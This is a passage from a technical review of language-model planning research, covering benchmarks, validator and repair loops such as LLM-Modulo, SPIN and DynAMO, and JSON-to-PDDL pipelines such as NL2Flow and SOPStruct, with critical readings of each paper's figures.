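| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (symbolic) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar are strong baselines, as each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the table are only four months apart. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so 245 is probably not the current limit.

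Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is small, however, and the systems are good at different types of problem. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best symbolic planner solved 31. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Taking the best planner for each type gives a total of 253, so running all three symbolic planners on every problem would have solved at least that many. This would still take far less computing power, because the planners need one processor core and can often finish in seconds, while the language models need clusters of GPUs.

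The results with random strings are harder to attribute to memorisation than the early Blocksworld scores. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone, but never the other four. Replacing the names with random strings reduced the number of problems it solved from 104 to 97 in the types it often recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognising a familiar puzzle therefore doesn't seem to explain much of its success.

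### Checking actions and knowing what is possible

Planning may also involve more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some were about single actions, such as which actions are possible now or what the state will be after one of them. Others were about all possible sequences of actions, such as which facts can never become true or which must become true in every successful plan.

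They then fitted several statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The one that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities that cannot make up for each other:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2).$$

$p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulty on each, and $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability. If the probabilities for the two abilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the model answers correctly 9.5% of the time.

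Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning, which covers checking actions and tracking the state, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. Structural enumeration, which covers working out what is reachable or unavoidable, stayed roughly flat. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on checking plans and 76.2% on predicting states, but 56.9% on questions about reachable facts and 6.9% on similar questions about actions.

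Giving the model a complete and correct list of reachable facts raised its score from 56.9% to 70.0%. Having it write a program to produce the list lowered the score to 35.4%, mostly because the model described the problem incorrectly in the program. The answer was correct whenever the program's list was correct.

A planner can find one plan without listing everything that is possible, so these results don't necessarily contradict Gemini's success. Huang and colleagues also tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, and they say that larger commercial models might behave differently. If the weakness persists, it should show up mainly in requests that can't be met, like the impossible goals that o1-preview failed to identify, because recognising those requires establishing that no sequence of actions will work.

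### The LLM-Modulo loop

Because VAL can say what is wrong with a plan, a program can send the error back and ask for another. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, made this the basis of a general design:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of checkers, which Kambhampati and colleagues call critics, examines it. Hard critics test things with a definite answer, such as preconditions, timing or a budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may themselves be language models.
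3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the loop ends and the plan goes to the user or the executor.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The feedback can be a bare "try again", one error, or a full list. Some critics can also suggest part of a replacement plan.

With VAL as the critic and at most 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of the package-delivery problems. It solved only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed anything close to a working plan. Kambhampati and colleagues also turned the budget and common-sense rules of a travel-planning benchmark into critics. The best methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had a success rate of 0.7% on that benchmark. The critics raised success about sixfold within ten rounds, which would still be only around 4%.

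The loop also withholds plans that fail its checks. GPT-4 alone gets a third of its plans right, but the user receives the wrong ones too and can't tell which they are. The loop gets 82% right and returns no plan for the other 18%. Any plan it returns is guaranteed to follow the rules given to the critics, but it may not find one, since that depends on what the model proposes.

### Can a model check its own plans?

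A critic such as VAL requires a formal description of every action, so it would be much easier if the model could criticise its own plan. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and Blocksworld. Self-criticism made the results worse in nearly every case, often because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got very different results at Google DeepMind. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in both studies.

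| Model and problems | No checking | Model checks itself | External validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

Ordinary Blocksworld was the exception to GPT-4's poor results, but self-criticism still achieved much less than VAL did. With Gemini, it did almost as well as the external validator. (The half-point lead on Mystery Blocksworld is well within the margin of error.)

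The models differ, but most of the improvement for Gemini seems to come from the instructions. Bohnet and colleagues told the model to check each action as VAL does, by looking up the preconditions, comparing them with the current state and writing out the next state. The Gemini figures in the table also use a majority vote of five checks. On a separate set of problems with up to seven blocks, without voting, self-criticism raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the description of the actions from the checking prompt lowered the final score to 74.4%, and removing the three-step procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. With only a general request to verify the plan, the score was 57.5%, only slightly above the score without self-criticism.

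Sun and colleagues' work on tool plans supports the same conclusion, since self-revision helped much more when the model had a list of errors to look for. Asking a model to "check your plan" probably helps little, but asking it to simulate the plan can help if the model is good enough. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, improved only modestly on package delivery and not at all on Blocksworld.

Self-criticism is weaker on harder problems. On the larger Blocksworld set, Gemini reached 79.5% by checking itself without voting, compared with 92.7% using the external validator. Gemini's most common error was accepting a plan that didn't work, so the 2.2-point gap on the smaller set understates the difference between the two methods. Both left roughly one problem in ten unsolved on that set, but the external validator identified which ones, whereas Gemini had approved many of its wrong plans.

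Stechly and colleagues also found that the detail of the feedback hardly mattered. Sending GPT-4 the original prompt again, without mentioning earlier mistakes, kept most of the benefit as long as a sound checker decided when to stop. Much of the apparent repair in these loops may therefore be repeated guessing. If GPT-4 had an independent 40% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 15 attempts would solve $1 - 0.6^{15}$, or 99.95%, of the problems. GPT-4 with VAL solved only 87%, because it gets some problems wrong every time.

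### Do models need an external checker?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves. They think a model retrieves something resembling plans it has seen, which would explain why models did so much worse when the names were disguised. They also argue that a program that uses the same amount of computation for every token can't be doing principled reasoning. They still think models are useful for suggesting plans and for helping people write down the rules that a checker needs.

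Reasoning models weaken this argument considerably. They use more tokens on harder problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems whose names were random strings. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the question of whether language models can plan is "settling", and that researchers should now ask what to build with them. The evidence supports them on the ability to produce plans.

External checking is useful even when models plan well. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up to the first o1 tests, already treats reasoning models as better but still fallible sources of plans for the LLM-Modulo loop. Corrêa and colleagues themselves relied on VAL to find out which plans worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and someone using it without a validator would not have known which. When VAL or a similar validator is available, there is little reason not to use it,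 because checking a plan takes very little computation compared with generating it. Having the model check its own plan makes more sense where nobody has written the rules down formally.

### From block puzzles to tool plans

PlanBench supplies complete and correct rules for every action, but most JSON tool plans lack them. A tool's documentation may not mention that the tool needs a login or overwrites a file. Language models can draft the missing rules, but Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu found in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* that the models got preconditions wrong more often than effects. A simulator using the drafted rules could approve a plan that fails when it runs.

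Tool plans are also easier than the puzzles in some ways. They are often short, and many of their steps can't interfere with each other. Two web searches, for example, don't compete for a robot hand or block each other's way. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly note that many early claims that models could plan came from tasks where such interactions didn't matter. A poor score on Blocksworld is therefore weak evidence about a plan made up of searches, but somewhat stronger evidence about one whose steps edit the same files or book the same rooms.

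Models probably plan better with ordinary tools than their Mystery Blocksworld scores suggest, because a name like `image-to-text` describes what the tool does. But a company's internal tools may have names that mean nothing to an outsider. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were random strings, so giving tools clear names and descriptions could be an easy way to get better plans.

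Finally, PlanBench plans are sequences, and simulating a sequence tests only one order, while a JSON plan with parallel steps allows several. If the data-and-images plan lacks the analysis step's dependency on the data download, it still passes a simulation in file order. But its remaining dependencies allow 15 orders, and the data is downloaded before the analysis in only 6 of them. A simulator for such plans must either try every allowed order or check that each precondition has a step that always supplies it in time and that no other step can undo it before it is needed.

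## NL2Flow and SOPStruct: combining JSON descriptions with a symbolic planner

Most tools lack the formal rules that PlanBench's simulator needs, but a large part of those rules would follow the same pattern for every tool. A tool can run once its inputs are available, and its outputs become available after it runs. A program can therefore write the PDDL from a JSON list of each tool's inputs and outputs.

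NL2Flow, from IBM Research, and SOPStruct, from JPMorgan, both combine JSON descriptions with a symbolic planner, but they use the planner differently. NL2Flow uses a language model to translate a request into JSON and leaves the planning to the symbolic planner. In SOPStruct, the language model writes the plan and the symbolic planner checks it.

### A workflow problem in JSON

Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, used NL2Flow to test language models both as planners and as translators. IBM also distributes it as a Python package, so developers can use a symbolic planner without learning PDDL. A small problem in its intermediate format looks roughly like this:

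```json
{"available_agents": ["find_address", "book_taxi"],
 "actuator_signature": {
   "find_address": {"in": [{"name": "username", "slot_fillable": true}],
                    "out": ["address"]},
   "book_taxi":    {"in": [{"name": "address", "slot_fillable": false}],
                    "out": ["booking"]}},
 "mappings": [],
 "available_data": [],
 "goal_agent_ids": ["book_taxi"]}
```

This JSON describes a problem and contains no plan. It lists the available actions, their inputs and outputs, the values known at the start (none here) and the actions that the user wants done. If a value is `slot_fillable`, the system may ask the user for it. The shortest plan has three steps:

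1. Ask for the username.
2. Run `find_address` on the username.
3. Run `book_taxi` on the address.

Kang calls a plan sound if every step can run, valid if it also achieves the goal, and optimal if no valid plan is shorter. Steps 1 and 2 alone are sound but not valid. If the user could also supply the address, the three-step plan would still be valid but no longer optimal, because asking for the address and booking the taxi takes only two steps. If the user could supply neither value, the right answer would be that no plan exists.

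NL2Flow generates such problems at random. For each one, it creates 30 variables and two to five actions with one to three inputs and outputs each, links some outputs to other actions' inputs, and picks one or two actions as goals. It then writes the problem in both English and PDDL. Since both versions come from the same structured description, no person or language model has to label the correct answers.

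Kang couldn't use VAL to check the plans because it doesn't support some of the PDDL features that NL2Flow uses. Instead, Kang had a symbolic planner try to reach the goal using every action in the language model's plan. If the planner needed extra steps, the language model had left out necessary actions. Separate rules rejected any plan that used a value before it was known or asked the user for one they couldn't supply.

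### How well the models planned

Kang tested open models on 2,296 problems. Llama-3.1-405B did best on the solvable ones, where 91% of its plans were sound, 85% valid (86% in the abstract) and 69% optimal. These were easy problems, and none needed more than eight steps.

With the unsolvable problems included, Llama-3.3-70B came first, with 77% valid plans and 64% optimal ones. It led mainly because it was better at recognising when no plan existed, which was difficult for every model. A more concise prompt cut its overall share of valid plans from 77% to 60%. Two older coding models never produced a plan that the software could read.

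None of the models was a reasoning model like those that did so well in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, so current frontier models would probably score much higher. The results still help compare direct planning with translation, because Kang tested the same models on both.

### Does translating into JSON help?

The first version of the paper and the latest one reach opposite conclusions. The first suggests that an intermediate translation may hurt performance. According to the latest abstract, translating the problem into JSON before symbolic planning "significantly improved success rates". The figures for Llama-3.1-405B show what changed:

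| Measure | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Output is valid JSON | 99% | 100% |
| JSON has every required element and nothing invented | 73% | 100% |
| Valid plan written directly, solvable problems | 85% | 85% |

The model's direct planning score stayed the same, while its translation score rose from below the planning score to above it. Since the model is the same, the most likely cause is a change in the prompt or the scoring. DeepSeek-V3 also reached 100% in the latest version.

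Neither version reports a test of the whole process, in which a symbolic planner solves the problems that the language model has translated. The first compares the share of perfect translations with the share of valid plans, which is a poor comparison because a translation can omit an action that the plan doesn't need. The improvement claimed in the latest version seems to be an inference. If the JSON is always complete and a symbolic planner can easily solve every problem, the combination should succeed on all 2,296 problems, including those where the right answer is that no plan exists.

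The inference is reasonable for these problems because they are tiny and running an action doesn't take away anything that another action needs. It is weaker for ordinary requests, because a program wrote the English in these problems from the same structured description that the model had to recover. A real user might ask for a taxi to the airport without mentioning that the system needs an address, let alone which tool can find it.

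Translation also depends heavily on the model. Granite-3.3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B failed to produce valid JSON more than 90% of the time. Constrained decoding could probably prevent most of these failures. It would help DeepSeek-Coder-33B less, because that model reliably wrote valid JSON but left out an average of more than six elements and invented more than six others.

Scale is another problem for symbolic planning. Kang notes that a business may have thousands of software interfaces, and that developers often must narrow the list by hand before a planner can find the best workflow in a reasonable time. According to *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines*, it was still unclear in 2026 which ways of combining language models with planners work in practice, partly because there were no standard prompts or large shared benchmarks.

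### SOPStruct and the corn casserole

Companies write standard operating procedures (SOPs) to tell staff how to do routine jobs. These are usually plain text, and they vary in style and detail. In *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to turn SOPs into DAGs.

GPT-4 first marks where each part of the procedure starts and ends, and a program cuts the text at those points. GPT-4 then breaks each part into subtasks and writes each one as a JSON object. The object has a name, a description, a category (such as a decision or a request for human input) and a list of dependencies. It also has separate fields for inputs available from the start, inputs from other subtasks, and outputs.

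One of their examples is a recipe. The cook mixes corn, crackers, egg, melted butter and pepper, puts the mixture in a buttered dish, dots it with the remaining butter and bakes it for an hour. It could become four subtasks:

| Subtask | Inputs from the start | Input from another subtask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | corn, crackers, egg, melted butter, pepper | none | mixture |
| Fill | buttered dish | filling | filled dish |
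| Dot | remaining butter | filled dish | topped dish |
| Bake | none | topped dish | casserole |

A program converts the table into PDDL, using four main predicates. `available` marks the things that exist now, `required-input` and `subtask-output` link each subtask to what it needs and produces, and `map` records that two names refer to the same thing. The only two actions are `execute-subtask`, which runs a subtask whose required inputs are available and makes its outputs available, and `assign`, which carries availability from one name to another. The goal is for the outputs of all the subtasks to be available.

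At the start, the ingredients and the buttered dish are available, so the planner can execute Mix, which makes `mixture` available. Fill requires `filling`, but no subtask produces an output with that name. Because a `map` fact links `mixture` to `filling`, the planner can use `assign` to make `filling` available. It then executes Fill, Dot and Bake, after which all four outputs are available.

Without the `map` fact, the planner could not continue past Mix and would report that no plan exists. It would report the same if two subtasks each needed the other's output, so the test detects circular dependencies as well as missing inputs.

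This job doesn't require a symbolic planner. Executing a subtask never makes anything unavailable, so a program could get the same answer by repeatedly running any subtask that is ready, much as Kahn's method does. Simulating every possible order of a parallel plan is also unnecessary. A separate check tests whether each subtask's dependency list includes every subtask it expects data from. If both tests pass, every order that the dependencies allow will work, provided that GPT-4 listed the inputs correctly.

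These simple predicates can't express that a step uses something up, so two subtasks could both use the same egg. They also can't express a choice between branches. For example, a procedure for handling bicycle orders might start production in one branch and send a rejection in another. The planner has to produce the outputs of both, so it would accept a later step that needs both the finished bicycle and the rejection letter, although no real order would produce both.

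### What SOPStruct achieved

Garg and colleagues tried SOPStruct on sequences of software calls, recipes and business processes. Every graph passed the planner's test. GPT-4 also judged whether each one contained all the relevant information from the original text. In the comparison methods, GPT-4 produced an ordinary written plan, a plan in the style of computer code, or a diagram in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes.

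| Procedures | SOPStruct, planner's test | SOPStruct, completeness | Best other method, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software calls | 100% | 95.7% | 78.5% |
| Recipes | 100% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Business processes | 100% | 94.0% | 71.7% |

The other methods scored between 62% and 90% on the structural test, but this comparison isn't fair because the planner can't read their output and GPT-4 estimated their scores instead. Completeness is a better comparison because GPT-4 scored every method, although it was scoring its own work.

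The lead is largest on business processes, where the code-style method left out details such as the volunteer fire brigade in a procedure for reporting accidents. Garg and colleagues suggest that dividing the text into parts prevents such omissions. This is plausible, but they report no results for SOPStruct without this step, so the JSON format could be responsible instead.

The gap between SOPStruct's own two scores is more informative, because GPT-4 found information missing even though every graph had passed the planner's test. In the casserole example, this could happen if GPT-4 left out the Dot subtask and had Bake take the filled dish. Every input would still be available, and the planner could not detect the missing butter because the goal consists only of the outputs of subtasks in the graph. Leaving out Dot also removes its output from the goal.

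The same can happen when a model translates a request for NL2Flow. If the user wants a taxi and approval for the trip, but `goal_agent_ids` lists only `book_taxi`, the symbolic planner will return an optimal plan for booking a taxi. Kang's tests would catch the omission by comparing the JSON with the original description, but a real request doesn't come with such a description.

### Solvable but not what the user asked for

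Rosa, Santos and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake gets through in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. The models received a correct PDDL description of the possible actions and a task in English, and had to write the rest of the problem: the objects, starting state, goal and anything to be minimised.

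The system accepted a problem if it parsed, used the given predicates correctly, had a solution that VAL approved, and passed review by a language-model critic. Otherwise, the system returned the errors for repair, up to twice. The researchers then compared the result with a reference problem, ignoring differences in object names. Each pair below gives the share of problems accepted and the share that matched the reference, with one worked example in the prompt. Each run had about 60 problems.

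| Problems | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium (blocks, grippers, floor tiles) | 58% / 42% | 98% / 91% | 100% / 97% |
| Depots, logistics, satellites | 48% / 65% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 67% |
| Problems with time or quantities | 73% / 7% | 97% / 13% | 100% / 22% |

As with TaskBench's exact match, a mismatch with the reference doesn't prove that a problem is wrong. GPT-5.5's results on depots, logistics and satellites suggest that many mismatches were harmless. When GPT-5.5 had no worked example, the system accepted all its problems, but only 67% matched the reference. One example raised the match rate to 98%, probably by showing the model the reference's conventions. On problems with time or quantities, an example raised the match rate only from 7% to 13%. The researchers had no test of equivalent meaning for these problems, so it is unclear how many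 mismatches were real errors.

In one task, a planetary rover has to collect a soil sample, send the data to its lander and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a problem with the right goal and a counter for recharges, but left out the instruction to minimise the counter. A planner could solve the problem, and the critic accepted it. VAL couldn't detect the omission because it checked the plan against this incomplete description.

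Repair mostly helped problems pass the checks. The next table shows GPT-4.1 mini's results without a worked example, before and after repair.

| Problems | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 33% → 50% | 18% → 20% |
| Depots, logistics, satellites | 40% → 42% | 67% → 57% |
| Time or quantities | 35% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

On depots, logistics and satellites, repair increased the number of accepted problems by one but reduced the number of matches by six. Bad advice from the critic may explain some of the lost matches. In a depot problem, the critic's feedback was that a crate could not be both clear and on top of another crate. "Clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate, so the original was correct and following the advice would have made it wrong.

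Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, comparing each problem with the English text. The critic was right in 13 cases. Nine of the 12 problems it had accepted were faithful to the text, but so were eight of the 12 it had rejected, so its verdict barely indicated whether a problem was faithful. The sample is small, and GPT-4.1 mini was the only critic audited. The newer models may be better critics.

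The researchers suggest testing whether plans for the generated problem also work for the reference problem, and vice versa. This test would tolerate harmless differences in wording, but it still requires a reference problem. For use outside a benchmark, they propose explaining the formal problem back to the user. That could work well for NL2Flow's goals, since a user who sees only "book a taxi" will probably notice that the approval is missing. The rover's missing instruction would be harder to spot, because everything the user saw would be correct.

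## SPIN and DynAMO: checking and repairing industrial maintenance plans

SPIN and DynAMO, which plan industrial maintenance, check only a plan's structure, so they don't need the formal description of every action that Rosa and colleagues' checks needed. Dhaval Patel of IBM co-wrote both papers and AssetOpsBench, the benchmark they use.

### Maintenance requests

To build the benchmark, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, worked with reliability engineers for 18 months and wrote 141 requests about data-centre cooling equipment. The data includes 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air handling units, and about 4,200 work orders (records of maintenance jobs) covering 11 years. Four agents, each a language model with its own tools, do the work:

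- The IoT agent downloads sensor readings.
- The time-series agent makes forecasts and looks for anomalies.
- The failure-mode agent works out which sensors would reveal which faults.
- The work-order agent looks up past jobs and drafts new ones.

The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). DynAMO uses the original 141, and SPIN adds 120 about other equipment.

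Some requests are traps. One asks for a forecast of Chiller 9's energy use in a particular week, and the right answer is that there isn't enough data, because the chiller was switched off. Another asks whether Chiller 9's work orders, anomalies and alerts from May and June 2020 justify recommending a new work order, or whether it is too early to decide. *SPIN* prints this plan for it:

| Step | Task | Agent | Depends on |
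|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve the work orders for May and June | Work order | None |
| 2 | Check for anomalies and alerts | Time series | 1 |
| 3 | Decide whether a new work order is needed | Failure mode | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Create the work order if step 3 recommends it | Work order | 3 |

The plan's structure is fine, but it has three problems that a structural validator can't detect. The time-series agent's tools need a data file, and no step downloads one. Step 2 doesn't seem to need the work orders from step 1, so the two could probably run in parallel. Step 4 goes further than the user asked, since the question was only whether to recommend a work order.

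### SPIN's validator and repair loop

SPIN's planner writes tagged text, with four lines for each step: a task, an agent, a dependency and an expected output. The validator applies these rules:

1. All four tags must be present, and each must appear the same number of times.
2. The numbers on each tag must run 1, 2, 3 and so on, without gaps.
3. A dependency must be either `None` or a list of step references such as `#S1`.
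4. Each reference must point to an earlier step.
5. Each agent's name must match one on the list of permitted agents.

The following plan, written to illustrate the rules, breaks two of them:

```
#Task1: Download Chiller 9's condenser water flow for June 2020
#Agent1: IoT Data Download
#Dependency1: None
#ExpectedOutput1: A file of flow readings

#Task2: Look for anomalies in the readings
#Agent2: Time Series Agent
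#Dependency2: #S1
#ExpectedOutput2: A list of anomalies

#Task3: Draft a work order for any anomalies found
#Agent3: WorkOrder Agent
#Dependency3: #S4
#ExpectedOutput3: A draft work order
```

In the wording of SPIN's own tests, the error list would be:

```
Dependency3 out of range [4]; valid 1..3
Dependency3 forward reference [4]; only past steps allowed
Agent2 unknown 'Time Series Agent'. Allowed: [...]
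```

The first two messages come from the same mistake. A correct repair changes two lines:

```
#Agent2: Time Series Analytics and Forecasting
#Dependency3: #S2
```

The error list includes the permitted agent names, so the first line is easy to fix. For the second, the list identifies `#S4` as wrong but doesn't show what should replace it. `None` would also pass the check, and the work-order agent could then start drafting before the search for anomalies had been done.

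The program requests a repair by sending the planner its original instructions, the faulty plan, the errors and an instruction to change as little as possible. The validator checks the new version, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the retries run out. If they run out, the loop reports a failure and doesn't pass the plan on.

### How many plans passed

*SPIN* tests the validator on 141 plans from each of five models, with and without the repair loop.

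| Model | Valid without repair | Valid with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 138 (97.9%) | 137 (97.2%) |
| Granite 4 H Small | 133 (94.3%) | 141 (100%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 105 (74.5%) | 105 (74.5%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98 (69.5%) | 141 (100%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 (2.1%) | 24 (17.0%) |

Across the five models, repair reduced invalid plans from 228 to 157. Nearly all of the improvement came from Llama, Granite and gpt-oss-120b. The loop eliminated all 43 of Llama's invalid plans, but Mistral Small had 36 both before and after, so an error list helps only if the model acts on it. Mistral Medium had one more invalid plan with repair. The loop returns valid plans unchanged, so the model probably made a new mistake when it wrote a fresh set of plans.

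The most common errors were unequal numbers of tags, unknown agents and gaps in the numbering. Even with repair, 102 of gpt-oss-120b's 141 plans had unequal numbers of tags, and 57 named an unknown agent (some had both errors). The content of its plans may still have been reasonable, since gpt-oss-120b came third out of 11 models when Patel and colleagues compared the wording and meaning of plans with reference plans.

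One possible cause is that the validator recognises a tag only at the start of a line. If a model puts a bullet or bold marks in front of `#Agent2`, the validator won't count it. The paper doesn't show any of gpt-oss-120b's failed plans, so this is a guess.

Constrained decoding would probably fix most of these errors more reliably than retrying, because a schema can require all four fields in every step and list the permitted agents. gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so developers can run it with any open-source constrained-decoding program.

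### Stopping a plan early

The other part of SPIN tries to avoid unnecessary steps. It considers the first step of a valid plan, then the first two, and so on, until it judges that the steps so far are enough to answer the user:

1. A language model called the simulator predicts what the latest step would produce. It receives summaries of similar past tasks from a database.
2. Another model call, the critic, compares this prediction with the user's question. It labels the question accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished, and decides whether the system can answer now.
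3. If the system can answer now and the label is either of the first two, SPIN stops there. Otherwise it adds the next step.

On the Chiller 9 plan, SPIN should ideally stop after step 3 without creating the work order. But the decision to stop depends on a prediction of the steps' results, and a partial answer is enough to end the plan.

The critic also doesn't follow its own output format very reliably. In *SPIN*'s example of a plan apparently rejected for looking up the wrong site, the critic's reply wasn't valid JSON, according to the log. The software treats any such reply as "not accomplished", so the verdict was right only by accident.

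The researchers compared SPIN with the original pipeline on 261 requests. They also tried removing the simulator and weakening the critic, but on fewer requests. All figures except those in the first column are averages per request.

| Version | Requests | Tasks run | Tool calls | Seconds | Tokens sent | Accomplished rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 261 | 4.07 | 11.81 | 198 | 111,530 | 0.638 |
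| SPIN | 261 | 2.39 | 6.82 | 144 | 117,593 | 0.706 |
| SPIN without simulator | 139 | 2.53 | 6.94 | 138 | 106,564 | 0.665 |
| SPIN with weakened critic | 141 | 2.87 | 7.73 | 194 | 154,002 | 0.619 |

SPIN cut the total number of executed tasks from 1,061 to 623 and the average time by 28%. But it used about 5% more language model input tokens and more than twice as many output tokens, because the simulator and critic require extra model calls. This is worthwhile if the tools are slow or expensive.

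The accomplished rate measures the share of executed tasks that succeeded, not the share of requests that the system answered, so its rise from 0.638 to 0.706 is less impressive than it looks. If steps 1 to 3 of the Chiller 9 plan succeed and the unwanted step 4 fails, the rate is 0.75. If SPIN stops after step 3, the rate becomes 1, although the user gets the same recommendation. Some of the increase could therefore come from skipping tasks that were likely to fail.

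The simulator may also have had an advantage on some requests, because its database came from runs on 39 of the benchmark's own scenarios and it could sometimes look up an earlier attempt at the same request. The 120 added scenarios would be a fairer test, since the simulator had no data about their equipment, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

### How much of the gain came from validation?

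Validation probably accounts for little of the improvement in quality. The researchers didn't run the most direct test, which would be to add only the validator and repair loop to the original pipeline. Both reduced versions of SPIN keep the validator, so they show what the simulator and critic contribute, but validation's share has to be inferred.

Invalid plans seem to have done little harm in the original pipeline. The main experiment used Llama 4 Maverick, which broke the validator's rules in about 30% of its plans without repair. Yet the original pipeline's error rate was only 0.009 per task, compared with 0.010 for SPIN, and all 261 of its runs executed at least one task. The original executor must have tolerated most of the faults that the validator rejects.

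An analysis of 95 requests that all four versions attempted supports this. Another language model checked each run for 14 types of failure. It found an average of 1.87 types per request for the original pipeline, 1.48 for SPIN, 1.53 for SPIN with the weakened critic, and 1.80 for SPIN without the simulator. That last version still had validated plans but was barely better than the original.

Most of SPIN's improvement was in avoiding repetition. The share of runs that repeated a step without making progress fell from 35.8% to 10.5%. SPIN was no better at asking for clarification when information was missing, and about half of the runs still failed to check an important claim properly.

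The repair loop may do more to shorten plans, since SPIN still ran only 2.87 tasks per request with the critic weakened. That test used a different set of requests from the main comparison, but easier requests are unlikely to explain the result, because the plans Llama 4 Maverick wrote for Patel and colleagues on the 141 original requests averaged 4.34 steps. A better explanation is that the repair prompt tells the planner to use the fewest tasks possible, and the program can send this prompt even when the validator has found no errors. If so, the saving comes from an instruction that any planning prompt could include.

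The researchers also tried SPIN without its database on 18 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark of more general tool use. The task completion score rose by 59% with gpt-oss-120b and by 23% with Llama 4 Maverick. gpt-oss-120b gained more even though its maintenance plans had rarely passed the validator. This also suggests that valid structure isn't the main source of the gains, but the evidence is weak because there were only 18 tasks and there are no figures for how many of these plans were valid.

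### DynAMO's guarantee

DynAMO applies similar rules to plans in JSON. Each step is one object, so there are no parallel lists of tags to match. If a check fails, DynAMO sends the specific error to the planner and asks for another plan, up to five times. If the plan still fails, DynAMO applies "safe defaults", replacing unknown agents with a default agent and deleting invalid dependencies.

These defaults make the paper's "pre-execution guarantee" possible, because the system can produce a structurally valid plan even if the planner keeps making mistakes. They can also make the plan worse. In the faulty Chiller 9 plan above, deleting the reference to `#S4` leaves the work-order step with no dependencies, so a parallel executor would start drafting the work order at the same time as it downloads the readings. The deletion also hides the mistake, because the new plan passes every check.

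It is also unclear when the defaults apply. The main text describes them as a last resort after the retries, but the pseudocode in the appendix applies them immediately to unknown agents and invalid dependencies. The paper doesn't report how many plans failed the first check or how often DynAMO used a default. A default may be better than no answer for a request that only reads data, but SPIN's choice to report a failure seems safer if the plan can create work orders.

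The researchers manually scored 11 workflows. DynAMO completed the task in eight, retrieved the right data in seven and used the agents in the right order in nine. The other two passed validation despite having the wrong order, although the researchers conclude that validation effectively prevents badly ordered workflows. They didn't compare the results with unvalidated plans, so they can't show how many errors the checks prevented.

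### How much time parallel execution saved

DynAMO can run the same plan one step at a time or start each step as soon as its dependencies allow. In the main experiment, parallel execution reduced the median time from 308.5 to 190.5 seconds, making it 1.62 times as fast. The most parallel plans ran up to 1.8 times as fast.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for a typical request. According to *DynAMO*, only about 40% of the plans had any steps that could run in parallel. The other 60% can't get faster, so the median speedup across plans should be close to 1. The 1.62 is the ratio between the median times of two sets of runs, not the median of the speedups for individual plans.

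Random variation is another problem. When the researchers ran one workflow five times in each mode, the median time was 802 seconds in sequence and 793 in parallel, a speedup of 1.01. The sequential runs took from 452 to 1,099 seconds, a range more than five times the 118 seconds saved in the main experiment, which had only three runs per workflow. The researchers emphasise that the parallel times were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 96 seconds compared with 239, but with five runs in each mode, that difference could also be chance.

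A plan can pass every structural check and still fail because the system lacks the capacity to run it. When ten workflows ran at once, an average of 0.6 failed, but with 20, an average of 19.6 failed. The researchers attribute this to overloaded model servers and databases, not faulty plans.

### What repair was worth in a competition

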